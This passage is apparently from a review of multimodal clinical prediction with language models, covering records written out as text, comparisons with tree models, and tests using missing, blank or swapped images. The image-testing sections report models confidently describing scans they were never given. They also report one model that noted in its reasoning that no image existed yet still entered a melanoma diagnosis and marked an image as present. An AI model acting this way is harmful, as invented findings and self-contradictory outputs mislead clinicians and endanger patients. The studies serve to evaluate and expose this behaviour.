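Most of the differences are small, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat all the runs with different random seeds. Changing only how the model compressed the notes moved its AUROC between 0.857 and 0.877, a wider range than the gap between events alone and events plus any single modality. With twenty futures per patient, the risk score can take only 21 values, which is coarse for a rare outcome. The order of the rows could easily change in another run. Still, the three extra modalities gave no visible benefit in this study.

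Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that X-rays are rare compared with other events, so at many points in a patient's stay there was no earlier X-ray to use. The second is that a model trained on all inputs at once tends to rely on whichever is easiest to learn from, which here was the dense stream of events. They say they cannot distinguish the first explanation from the possibility that X-rays add little information about the risk of death once the rest of the record is known.

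### Wearable sensors

Smartwatches produce far more data than hospital records contain, but almost none of it is labeled with a diagnosis. *SensorLM* (2025) therefore generated text descriptions of the signals automatically and trained models to connect the signals with the descriptions, using 59.7 million hours of data from over 103,000 people.

Google's more recent SensorFM keeps the signals outside the language model. Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, trained it to fill in hidden stretches of sensor data from five million people. They then froze it and fitted linear predictors to its embeddings for 35 tasks, in a separate group of 13,985 people from three studies. These predictors beat ones based on hand-designed features, such as summaries of the sensor data, on 34 of the 35 tasks. They beat predictors based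 only on age, sex and similar facts on 24 of 30 tasks. Some tasks unfairly favour those facts, such as predicting the Framingham risk score, which is calculated partly from age and sex.

A language model then calls SensorFM as a tool and uses its predictions to write a health summary. Four clinicians rated these summaries for 31 real people as more specific, more appropriate to the person and safer than summaries by a language model that processed the sensor data directly. The ratings were not statistically worse than those for summaries based on the true measurements. The sample is small, because the 1,860 ratings cover only 31 people, with each clinician scoring three versions of the summary on five criteria. The clinicians also judged the text, which can be well written even when the prediction behind it is wrong.

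For risk prediction, the tool design has an advantage over projection because the risk estimate comes from a separate predictor, which developers can test and recalibrate without changing the language model. But the language model gets only the predictions that these tools were built to make, and can't extract anything else from the signal.

### What old records cannot show

Every patient in MDS-ED had an ECG soon after arrival and every patient in INSPECT had a CT scan, in each case because a doctor ordered it. The results apply to patients whose doctors order these tests, and don't show how a model would perform if a hospital ran ECGs on everyone, which is one way it might want to use such a model.

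Some predicted outcomes, such as intensive care admission, are doctors' decisions. Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues point out that admission depends on free beds and local habits as well as on how sick the patient is. A model can score well by learning when the doctors in Boston admit people, but this would be of little use to those doctors.

Deaths in old records also depend on the treatment patients received. Suppose doctors quickly recognise that certain patients are in danger, put them on ventilators and save most of them. These patients will have a low death rate in the records, and a model trained on those records will give similar patients a low risk. If doctors rely on that score and treat such patients less urgently, more of them will die. A retrospective test cannot detect this harm because its patients were treated before the model existed, so the low risk would count as a correct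 prediction.

Another weakness is that a record often gives the time a nurse took a blood sample, while the result may have arrived an hour later. A model given every value timestamped in the first 90 minutes may therefore have data that no doctor had by then.

UniPACT and PRISM both build on MedGemma, which Google trained partly on X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR. MIMIC-CXR comes from the same hospital as MDS-ED, so some test patients may have been in MedGemma's training data. The effect is probably small because neither system receives an X-ray or a name, but ruling it out would require comparing the patient lists.

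These tables nearly always compare models with other models. Xue and colleagues list the lack of a comparison with clinicians as a limitation, and Tang and colleagues did not make one either. An AUROC of 0.92 for death may come mostly from patients whom any emergency doctor would recognise as dying. A hospital needs to know whether the model identifies patients whom the staff would have missed, early enough to help them. Testing this requires predictions made before the outcomes are known, as in *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026), which tests whether chest X-rays add anything to the rest of the record.

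## Retrospective studies that write the record out as text

A hospital can avoid encoders and projectors by writing the whole record out as text and fine-tuning an ordinary language model on it. UniPACT writes out only 13 values as text, and PRISM became less accurate when its developers wrote out 470. Other groups have used text as the only input, and some of their models have outperformed fusion models.

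### Notes and measurements in one text

Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues tried this on three different tasks in *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (July 2026). They list each patient's measurements by name (one line reads "Heart Rate: 76.09, 78.75, 76.88, 69.75"), add the clinical note underneath and fine-tune a pretrained model to output the answer. A new task requires changing the text and labels but not the architecture.

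The task of predicting death in hospital used 21,139 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, with the admission note and 13 measurements from the first 48 hours. The triage task used over 18,000 ambulance records from a German emergency department, and the model had to reproduce the urgency level that staff assigned on arrival. In the third task, the model predicted at each outpatient visit whether a transplanted kidney would fail within 360 days, using records from 1,516 patients. For this task, the team trained on the earliest 70% of the records and tested on the latest 20%.

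They fine-tuned two kinds of model. Llama 3.1, Gemma, Qwen3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 are ordinary language models, mostly with about 8 billion weights, and they learn to write the correct label as the next token. ModernBERT is a text encoder, many times smaller, which outputs embeddings that one added layer turns into a prediction. (The paper is inconsistent about sizes. It lists Gemma with 2 billion weights in one place and 9 billion in another.)

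| Task and measure | Comparison model | ModernBERT | Best larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, AUROC | 0.90 (fusion) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Death in hospital, AUPRC | 0.60 (fusion) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Triage, macro F1 | 0.40 (fusion) | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Graft failure, AUROC | 0.89 (boosted trees) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Graft failure, AUPRC | 0.43 (boosted trees) | 0.45 | 0.47 |

ModernBERT matched the larger models on death and nearly matched them on graft failure, so most of the benefit came from the method rather than model size. Size seemed to matter only on triage. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that the larger models handle short, abbreviated ambulance notes better because they were trained on far more text.

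The paper gives no confidence intervals. If about 12% of the 3,236 test patients died, as in MIMIC-IV's intensive care stays, each AUROC for death is uncertain by about ±0.02. All the models made predictions for the same patients, so the 0.03 lead over the fusion model is probably real. But the fusion model was not a strong baseline. It combined a text encoder for the notes with a recurrent network for the measurements, and its AUPRC of 0.60 was barely above the 0.59 of the recurrent network alone. The team did not try gradient-boosted trees on this task.

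The triage result is less dramatic than it looks because macro F1 gives every urgency level equal weight, however few patients are in it. Weighting each level by its number of patients shrinks the best model's lead over fusion from 16 points to 6 (0.63 against 0.57). That model still put more than a third of the patients in the wrong category. The category counted as correct is also only the one staff chose, just as intensive care admission in MDS-ED reflects a staff decision.

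For graft failure, the language models were compared with a tree-based model that a transplant centre is already evaluating in a trial. The language models had an AUROC of 0.90 and the trees 0.89, but these figures are rounded, so the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to 0.02. More importantly, the trees used only tabular data, while the language models also had the doctors' notes. When the language models received only the same kind of data as the trees, they scored 0.86 to 0.88. Their lead therefore came from the notes, and trees with access to the notes might have kept up.

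The paper doesn't report calibration either. Its "modalities" are notes and measurements, with no images or waveforms, so the results provide no evidence on whether text could replace the projectors in UniPACT or PRISM.

### The cost of the larger model

A year earlier, some of the same researchers had been less enthusiastic about large models. *Integrating Text and Time-Series into (Large) Language Models to Predict Medical Outcomes* (Ben Cheikh Larbi, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 with the much smaller BioClinicalBERT on what appears to be the same mortality task. Llama had a higher AUROC (0.908 against 0.895) but a lower AUPRC (0.601 against 0.640).

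BioClinicalBERT had a higher AUPRC than Llama without seeing most of the note text. It accepts only 512 tokens, and the measurements took up 309 on average, which left room for about 195 tokens of notes that averaged 683. Llama could read the full notes. Giving Llama hourly values instead of six averages per measurement raised its AUPRC to 0.625, still below BioClinicalBERT's.

Each pass through the training data took Llama about two hours and 2,107 kilojoules, against under three minutes and 44 kilojoules for BioClinicalBERT, though on different graphics cards. The difference matters less after training, since Llama needed 39 seconds and less than 4 watt-hours to predict outcomes for 100 patients, which almost any ward could manage. Hardware is more likely to be the obstacle for a hospital, because Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues used a 48-gigabyte graphics card to fine-tune Llama. They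 would choose the smaller model where hardware is limited.

### Language models against gradient-boosted trees

Tree-based models are the natural alternative to language models for structured records, and which performs better depends largely on the amount of training data. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison in *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*. They replaced each medical code with its description in words, listed the descriptions with any values, and ran the list through Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a language model adapted to output a single embedding for a text. They kept the model frozen and fitted a logistic regression to the embeddings.

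The test covered 15 tasks, such as predicting readmission, abnormal laboratory results and new diagnoses, on 6,739 patients at Stanford. The trees received counts of each code in the record, along with values and the time periods in which events occurred. With all the training data, the average AUROC was 0.769 for the language model and 0.777 for the trees, with confidence intervals of about ±0.025. The next table counts the tasks on which one of the two was significantly better.

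| Training examples with and without the outcome | Language model better | No significant difference | Trees better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of each | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 64 of each | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| All available | 2 | 10 | 3 |

This is expected, because trees start with no medical knowledge and have to learn from the patients alone that, for example, a diuretic and a diagnosis of heart failure often point to the same problem. A language model has been trained on text about both. Eight patients are far too few to learn such links from, but with 64 of each kind the trees mostly catch up.

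The comparison also depends on the quality of the trees. The benchmark's original trees only counted codes, and Hegselmann and colleagues improved them substantially by adding the values and times. Their language model would have looked considerably better against the original trees. A paper that reports beating "traditional machine learning" without describing the features may therefore have beaten a weak baseline.

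The team repeated the test on 387,464 people in UK Biobank, where the language model's average AUROC was 0.751 and the trees' was 0.708. The records there contained only codes, without values, and many outcomes were very rare, which probably hurt the trees. The trees still did better at predicting hospital admission (0.709 against 0.698). The main practical advantage of text is that a language model needs only a code's description in words, so it can handle codes from any hospital. CLMBR-T-Base, a specialised model trained on 2.57 million Stanford records, had matched the language model at Stanford, but in UK Biobank it recognised only 16% of the codes and scored 0.736.

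Hegselmann and colleagues also tried fine-tuning. With 128 training examples of each kind, the frozen embeddings scored 0.733, and two fine-tuned versions scored 0.717 and 0.719. This seems to contradict the result for PRISM, which lost almost nine points when its language model was frozen. Fine-tuning probably helped PRISM because it had over a hundred times as much training data, and because its language model received projected vectors unlike anything in its pretraining. A model that receives text can already process its input without further training.

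#### Prompting without training

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models with 5 text encoders and 11 conventional methods. The best conventional model for predicting death from structured MIMIC-IV records was AdaCare, a neural network designed for health records, which reached an AUROC of 0.943 when trained on the full dataset. GPT-5 reached 0.813 without any training on the task. GPT-4o reached 0.762 without examples and 0.860 with a few solved examples in its prompt, compared with 0.800 for AdaCare trained on ten examples. Both GPT models have since been replaced, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap to AdaCare trained on the full dataset.

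The order reverses for notes. On MIMIC-III notes from the first 24 hours, DeepSeek-R1 predicted death with an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 with 0.898, both without fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned text encoder, GatorTron, reached 0.880, even though it was pretrained partly on notes from this database. Zhu, Gao and colleagues also report AUROCs of up to 0.979 for death in MIMIC-IV, but those come from discharge summaries, which describe the outcome. The team treats this task as document classification rather than prediction.

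Adding structured data to the discharge summary in the prompt lowered GPT-5's AUROC from 0.863 to 0.738 for readmission within 30 days and from 0.976 to 0.920 for death. In the fine-tuned models of Ravichandran and colleagues, adding measurements to the notes helped in every case. Fine-tuning can teach a model how much weight to give each source, whereas a prompted model has to weigh them without that training. The best position for the values also depended on their format, with a plain list working best before the note and full sentences working better after it.

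Small models need training even more than large ones. El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Clinical Text Enough?*, studied 2,254 stays for heart failure at a Paris hospital, where 11% of patients died within three months of discharge. They asked three language models with 4 to 7 billion weights to output 1 for death or 0 for survival. The F1 scores for death were mostly between 0.20 and 0.26. Predicting death for every patient gives an F1 of 0.20 (precision 0.11, recall 1), and some of the models did that. Another, when given the table, predicted that every patient would survive.

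Writing the table out as sentences didn't help, with F1 scores of 0.19. El Khettari and colleagues scored only the models' text answers, so the underlying probabilities may have ranked patients somewhat better than those answers suggest. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues calculated an AUROC of 0.514 for Llama 3.1 on notes alone, without fine-tuning and with a software-optimised prompt. The same model scored 0.856 after fine-tuning.

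Simple methods worked well on the French data. Logistic regression on 41 variables had an AUROC of 0.790, and the best text encoder had 0.758. A small classifier trained to combine the two predicted risks reached 0.838, a statistically significant improvement over either. Nobody combined the transplant centre's tree models with a text encoder in this way, although that would have been a fairer baseline for the fine-tuned language models.

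### Summaries in words, and the record as a picture

Some groups convert the data into prose before making the prediction. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to describe each patient's measurements in up to five sentences without specific numbers. When Llama predicted death from these descriptions instead of the numbers, its AUROC dropped from 0.908 to 0.889. BioClinicalBERT's AUPRC fell much further, from 0.640 to 0.523.

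The example in their paper suggests why. The patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness from 3 to 15, was 11 throughout the two days, a clear reduction. The description covers heart rate, breathing, blood pressure, oxygen and temperature, but not consciousness. It also calls the temperature "slightly elevated", although the highest average was 37.06 °C. A predictor given only the description cannot recover the missing score. In a separate test, removing the coma scale from the numbers lowered BioClinicalBERT's AUPRC by about 3 points.

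In *MoMA* (Gao, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a "specialist" language model writes a summary of the X-ray or the laboratory results, another model merges this with the clinical notes, and a third makes the prediction. Only the third needs fine-tuning, so the developers can replace the X-ray model with a better one without retraining a projector, and they don't need large collections of matched images and text. They used private records from the University of Wisconsin because public datasets may have been in the language models' pretraining data.

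For 2,722 trauma patients, the system graded chest injuries from notes and X-rays with a macro F1 of nearly 0.85, better than a fine-tuned LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA. Trained coders had determined the severity from the patients' charts, so the task was partly to extract information already in the notes and did not involve predicting future outcomes. Removing the X-ray summaries worsened performance, while adding laboratory results did not improve it.

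The other task was to detect unhealthy alcohol use from the notes and laboratory values of about 2,000 hospital patients. It is a better test because the right answer came from a questionnaire, not from the chart. The system's AUROC was around 0.75, compared with 0.641 for an older type of neural network that used only text and was trained on the same patients. The system also beat a version of that network trained on 54,915 hospital encounters.

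The weak point of this approach is the specialist model that summarizes the image. Gao and colleagues describe a patient whose X-ray summary correctly ruled out severe findings, which let the system grade the injury as moderate when the notes alone had led to a grade of severe. A wrong summary can also mislead the system. Two of the open models in Kale and Bajwa's study failed to detect any of the 432 collapsed lungs. A specialist model that performed this badly would report no collapsed lung, and the models that rely on its summary have no image to check.

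In a medRxiv preprint from September 2026, Guo, Jin and colleagues turned everything into pictures instead of text, including the vital signs, notes, heart tracings and X-rays from 74,829 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV. A frozen vision transformer, an image encoder rather than a language model, condensed each picture to 1,024 numbers. According to Yesil Science's *AI turns ICU medical records into simple images* (2026), this gave an AUROC of 0.852 for death within 48 hours and 0.699 for acute kidney injury. The team tested it only on patients from the same database.

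Oddly, the system retained 98.9% of its performance at predicting death within 48 hours when the researchers kept only 1% of the pixel area. If they did this by shrinking the pictures, each side would be a tenth of its original length, and letters 20 pixels high would become 2 pixels high, too small for any model to read a potassium value. The predictions might then depend on coarse features, such as how much of the page is filled, which would partly reflect how many tests the staff had ordered. Such features can be useful for prediction, but they are different information from the patient's measurements.

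### When text should win and when it must lose

Text can easily represent missing hospital data. If nobody measured a patient's lactate, the list can leave out the line or write "NA", as the transplant prompts do. PRISM needs a number for every variable, so Shafiq and colleagues fill each gap with the median of the training patients, which makes a patient without a test look like one with a typical result. Text also suits tasks in which much of the evidence is in the notes, if the notes are written in time for the prediction. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026) used data from the first six hours of intensive care. The only usable text in MIMIC-IV at that point was the radiology report, which existed for 19.6% of stays.

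Numerical precision is a smaller problem than one might expect. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues fine-tuned models on the measurements alone, written as text, and got AUROCs of 0.887 for BioClinicalBERT and 0.882 for Llama, at least as good as the 0.87 of the recurrent network in the later study. But when a model is kept frozen, its ability to use numbers seems to depend on its size. In the Stanford tests, replacing the 8-billion-weight model with a 0.6-billion-weight one lowered the AUROC for abnormal laboratory results from 0.842 to 0.742, while the other groups of tasks lost only 0.02 to 0.03. A tidier layout of the laboratory values raised the larger model's AUROC for these results to 0.859.

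Written explanations are less reliable than the models' predicted scores. In *ClinicRealm*, five clinicians rated the reasoning of the language model that best predicted death from structured data. They gave it 4.1 out of 5 for completeness but 3.4 for accuracy and safety, because it sometimes misread the dense numbers or invented details. PRISM avoids the need to read digits by projecting each variable into a vector.

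Length is a harder limit, because the Stanford patients average about 6,200 recorded events, far more than fit into the 8,192 tokens that Hegselmann and colleagues allowed. They therefore kept only the most recent entry for each code. A patient whose creatinine, a marker of kidney function, has just risen from 0.8 to 1.4 then looks the same as one whose creatinine has been 1.4 for years. Keeping the first entry instead was much worse (0.721 against 0.769), and adding dates and times did not help.

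Longer text can make predictions worse even when it fits in the model's context window. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did best with 4,096 tokens, and two older embedding models did best with 1,024 to 2,048 and got much worse at 8,192. The trees improved when they were given a longer history, since an extra year only changes some counts in their table. They also need very little compute, while the language model took nearly 22 hours to encode the benchmark, compared with 6 minutes for CLMBR-T-Base. One remedy is to process the history in advance. Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026), in *Cached Summary Embeddings for Memory-Efficient EHR Inference*, compress a patient's past events into 768 numbers, which take up 5 kilobytes, so the predictor has to process only this summary and the recent events.

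Text can't fully represent a waveform, because a heart tracing is too long to write out in numbers and a written report omits much of the signal. Ismukhamedova and colleagues gave their model the measurements and diagnostic statements that ECG machines print, and saw no measurable improvement in predicting death within 30 days. The model never received the tracing itself, so the tracing could still be useful. *ECG Mirage* (2026) tests models that receive the record as text and the tracing as an image, and concludes that vision-language models underuse the tracing.

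## Tests with missing, blank or wrong inputs

A record written out as text can omit a missing laboratory value, but when an X-ray fails to upload, the question still refers to an image and the model may answer it anyway. Researchers test for this by removing or changing the image, keeping the question the same, and checking whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer with the patient's X-ray, with no X-ray and with somebody else's, the X-ray did not affect the answer, even if the answer is right.

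The test is easy to run and works on commercial models because it needs only their answers. It can't show why an answer stayed the same. The projector may have lost the relevant detail, the text backbone may not have used it, or the question alone may have contained enough information to answer it.

### Descriptions of images that do not exist

The simplest test is to ask a model about an image without sending one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) built such a test, Phantom-0, from 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" A mirage is an answer that describes the absent image without any sign of doubt. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

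All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Telling the models to base statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations, raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. GPT-5 wrote a normal chest X-ray report with the usual headings. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a large stroke from a brain scan it had not been given.

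The invented findings also tended towards serious disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of image, without supplying any image. Diseases far outnumbered normal results, and heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma were among the most common answers. The prompt included the false line "number of image attachments: 1". That makes the mistake more understandable, but a hospital's software could send the same line after a failed upload.

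These models have since been replaced, and retests on newer ones have had mixed results. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) used the same false line with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts asked about a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a mole, and either gave the patient's age, sex and race in one of 12 combinations or left them out. The models had to fill in a form whose diagnosis field could be left empty. They invented a diagnosis in 18% of the 11,700 requests, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*.

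The three models differed a lot in how often they gave a diagnosis. Gemini rarely did, and its highest rate was about 6%. GPT-5.4 gave some diagnoses for every combination of patient and image, and named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for 77% of the 32-year-old Black patients asking about a chest X-ray. Claude refused in 30 of the 36 combinations, but diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses to a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole". When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", Claude refused all 100 times. A test that uses only one wording could easily miss such diagnoses.

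In 62 of those 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no image but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. A person reading the reasoning would probably notice the problem, but a program that copies the diagnosis field into a patient's file would record melanoma anyway. In all 100 responses, Claude also entered "true" in the form's field for whether an image was present.

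The newest models did better on a blank image. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) replaced 183 images with a uniform grey one and tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. None reported a finding, and all asked for a better image. The prompt listed that request as a permitted answer, whereas Phantom-0 gave the models no such hint. Models have probably improved, but some of the difference must come from the prompts.

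### High scores without the images

Models can also correctly answer questions about images they were not given. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with them, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

The ratio overstates the problem somewhat because guessing also produces right answers. On VQA-RAD, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, a model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them would get a ratio of 50/70, or 71%. The paper also states that every model scored more without images than it gained from them. Its own counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, contradict this. The model scored 32% without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points.

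Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion weights on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On a held-out test, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the model had no access to the images, the wording of the questions and the pattern of the wrong options must give away many of the answers. The model could learn these patterns from its 100,000 training examples, while the radiologists presumably hadn't trained on such questions.

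*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found similar shortcuts. GPT-5 scored 80.9% on image cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 67.6% without the images. On cases from the medical journal JAMA, its score dropped only from 86.6% to 82.9%. Gu and colleagues then tested 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Without the images, GPT-5 still answered 37.7% correctly, against 20% for random guessing. The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is the better behaviour. When the team replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%, so it had been relying on familiar combinations of options.

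In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), GPT-5.6 received only the five answer options of text questions, without the question, and picked the right one 42.9% of the time. Some options are false whatever the question, and sometimes the options reveal the question.

Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method misses some of these questions. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when they told it to guess than when they left out the image without saying so. They suggest that the model works differently when it behaves as though an image exists. The result would also fit a simpler explanation, that being told to guess makes a model more cautious.

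Their remedy, B-Clean, runs every model being compared without images and removes each question that any of them answers correctly. This removed 74 to 77% of the questions from three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after this removal. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

B-Clean also removes many questions that models answered correctly by luck. If three models guess at random among five options, the chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.8³ = 49%, so the method would discard about half of a perfect benchmark. It keeps the questions whose text misled all three models, which may be why GPT-5.1 then scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models that took part.

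Some medical questions do depend on the image. On *OpenMedReason* (2026), a benchmark with explanations, blank images lowered five models' accuracy by about 25% and their scores for reasoning quality by 30 to 51%. But *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) reports that replacing an image with a similar one lowered four models' scores by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. The closest match for a normal chest X-ray is usually another chest X-ray, quite possibly also normal, so the right answer may often have stayed the same. A fair test has to control for whether the replacement image changes the right answer.

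### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions based on MIMIC-CXR. They asked most of the questions three times: with the patient's own X-ray, with one from another patient who had the same label for the finding in question, and with one from a patient who had the opposite label. A model that reads X-rays perfectly would keep all its correct answers with the same-label X-ray and change all of them with the opposite-label X-ray.

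The table covers six systems and a control with no language model. The control is a simple classifier on the output of RAD-DINO, a frozen X-ray encoder. Figures are percentages.

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 58.2 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
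| MedGemma 27B, text only | 55.3 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 46.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| Image-only classifier | 72.2 (73% of questions) | 17.7 | 59.5 |

LLaVA-Med received the X-rays and answered "Yes" to every question. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often after each of the two swaps, so its changes did not depend on the finding. The text-only MedGemma, which received no images, outperformed both. It scored 91.8% on one group of 452 questions, but the finding was present in every case, so always answering "Yes" would have scored 100%. With equal weight on patients with and without the finding, its accuracy was 49.4%, about chance.

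The first three models do use the image, although they kept about half of their correct answers when the right answer had reversed. The image-only classifier, which cannot rely on the question's wording, also kept 40% of its answers because it misreads many X-rays. Measured against this classifier, the models' shortfall is moderate. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

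Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. MedGemma 1.5 changed 33.5% of its correct answers and Gemma 4 changed 29.8%, while the image-only classifier changed 6.3%. The classifier's only input was the image, so it must have found evidence outside the blacked-out region. An answer that stays the same when one region is removed may therefore still come from the image.

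The models also behaved differently from one another without a usable X-ray. Gemma 4 declined every question about a finding when there was no image. Given a photograph of a cat, it mostly replied that it could not answer because the image showed no chest. Qwen3-VL kept 64% of its correct answers with no image.

### Erased lesions and misleading pairs

Swapping whole X-rays also changes the patient, the scanner and the position of the body. Gurram and colleagues changed only the finding. In 219 medical images, including colonoscopies, X-rays and brain scans, they used software to fill in the lesion with plausible surrounding tissue. For comparison, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. Their main measure is

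$$\text{ESG} = P(\text{finding not reported} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{finding not reported} \mid \text{control edit})$$

The evidence sensitivity gap (ESG) is 1 for a model whose answers follow the lesion exactly, and 0 for one that always gives the same answer or reacts only to signs of editing.

The nine commercial models identified 83 to 89% of the lesions in the original and control images. But they also reported the lesion in 41% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 62% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the images that no longer contained it. Their ESGs ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. Cautionary prompts, worked examples and the highest reasoning setting did not solve the problem in the three models that the team tried them on.

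Erasure can be incomplete, so two specialists read a sample of images without knowing which had been edited. They still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images, so many of the answers counted as model errors may have been correct. On the 20 images that the specialists accepted as free of the finding, the models reported it 43.3% of the time (95% interval 32 to 56%). The effect therefore remains after this check, but the sample is small and each type of image has had only one reader so far.

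These are mostly the same models that never reported a finding on a blank image, so passing that test evidently doesn't guarantee that an answer about a real image rests on the relevant part of it. The models may react to things that usually accompany a lesion, such as an instrument in the picture. They may also report findings too often, since they did so on 9 to 31% of unedited images without a lesion.

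A second image can also mislead a model. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 40 real chest X-rays with synthetic photographs of patients. In each case, one photograph fitted the disease suggested by the X-ray, and the other showed something similar but unrelated, such as acne instead of chickenpox. When shown only the unrelated photographs, Claude Fable 5.1 wrongly reported a significant abnormality in 25% of cases, Gemini 4 Argon in 35% and GPT-6 Astra in 37.5%. With the X-ray added, these rates rose to 45%, 45% and 57.5%. For example, GPT-6 Astra correctly described a harmless birthmark when it saw only the photograph, but called it a bruise when the X-ray suggested an injury.

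When the two images fit together, the X-ray helped, lowering GPT-6 Astra's rate of false findings from 12.5% to 2.5%. Doctors routinely and sensibly use one source to interpret another. But if a model reports its interpretation as something visible in the photograph, a doctor would count the same evidence twice. The figures are rough because each condition had 40 photographs, and the increase for Gemini alone was not statistically significant.

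### Why training tolerates a model that ignores the image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training loss. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Under the usual loss, the best possible model reaches H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both the question and the image are known. A model that ignores the image can do no better than H(A | Q). The gap between them is

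$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignores image}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

The last term is the conditional mutual information, which is how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If it is small, a model that ignores the image can reach nearly the same training loss as one that uses it. Ahmed and colleagues call this loss-equivalence.

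Suppose 10% of patients die in hospital, and their X-rays split them into two equal groups with risks of 12% and 8%. A model that ignores the X-ray gives everyone 10%, and its average loss is

$$-0.10 \ln 0.10 - 0.90 \ln 0.90 = 0.3251$$

A model that uses the X-ray has a loss of 0.3669 in the first group and 0.2788 in the second, for an average of 0.3228. Ignoring the X-ray raises the loss by about 0.002 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.7%. If the task is instead to detect a collapsed lung, half of the X-rays show one, and the image always shows whether the lung has collapsed, then ignoring the image raises the loss by ln 2 = 0.693 nats, about 310 times as much.

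Outcome prediction is therefore more prone to this problem than image questions. Q also includes the rest of the record. If age and blood tests explain part of the difference between the 12% and 8% groups, the X-ray adds even less than 0.002.

More data of the same kind can separate the two models, so Ahmed and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that it cannot. Any positive gap favours the model that uses the image, and the evidence accumulates with each patient. Over 1,000 patients, the total difference in the example is 2.2, which random variation could easily hide. Over 100,000 patients it is 224. A developer with enough patients and careful training should be able to teach a model to use a weakly informative image. But the language model already handles text well, so it can reduce the loss quickly without the image, and training may stop before it learns subtler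 patterns.

Their second result concerns images that are missing altogether. Training data contain no questions with absent or wrong images, so the loss places no constraint on what the model does with them. Ahmed and colleagues then assume that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually go with such a question:

$$p(a \mid q, \text{no image}) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv$$

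Here p̂(v | q) is how likely image v is for question q, judging by the model's training data. People tend to photograph and publish what is remarkable, so these images lean towards disease, which would explain the invented heart attacks and melanomas. This also fits Vohra's results, because adding the patient's age, sex and race to the question changes which image is likely. Sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans and melanoma in older white men, and Vohra notes that he cannot separate bias from knowledge of these facts with his data. The averaging is an assumption about the model's behaviour that nobody has observed directly.

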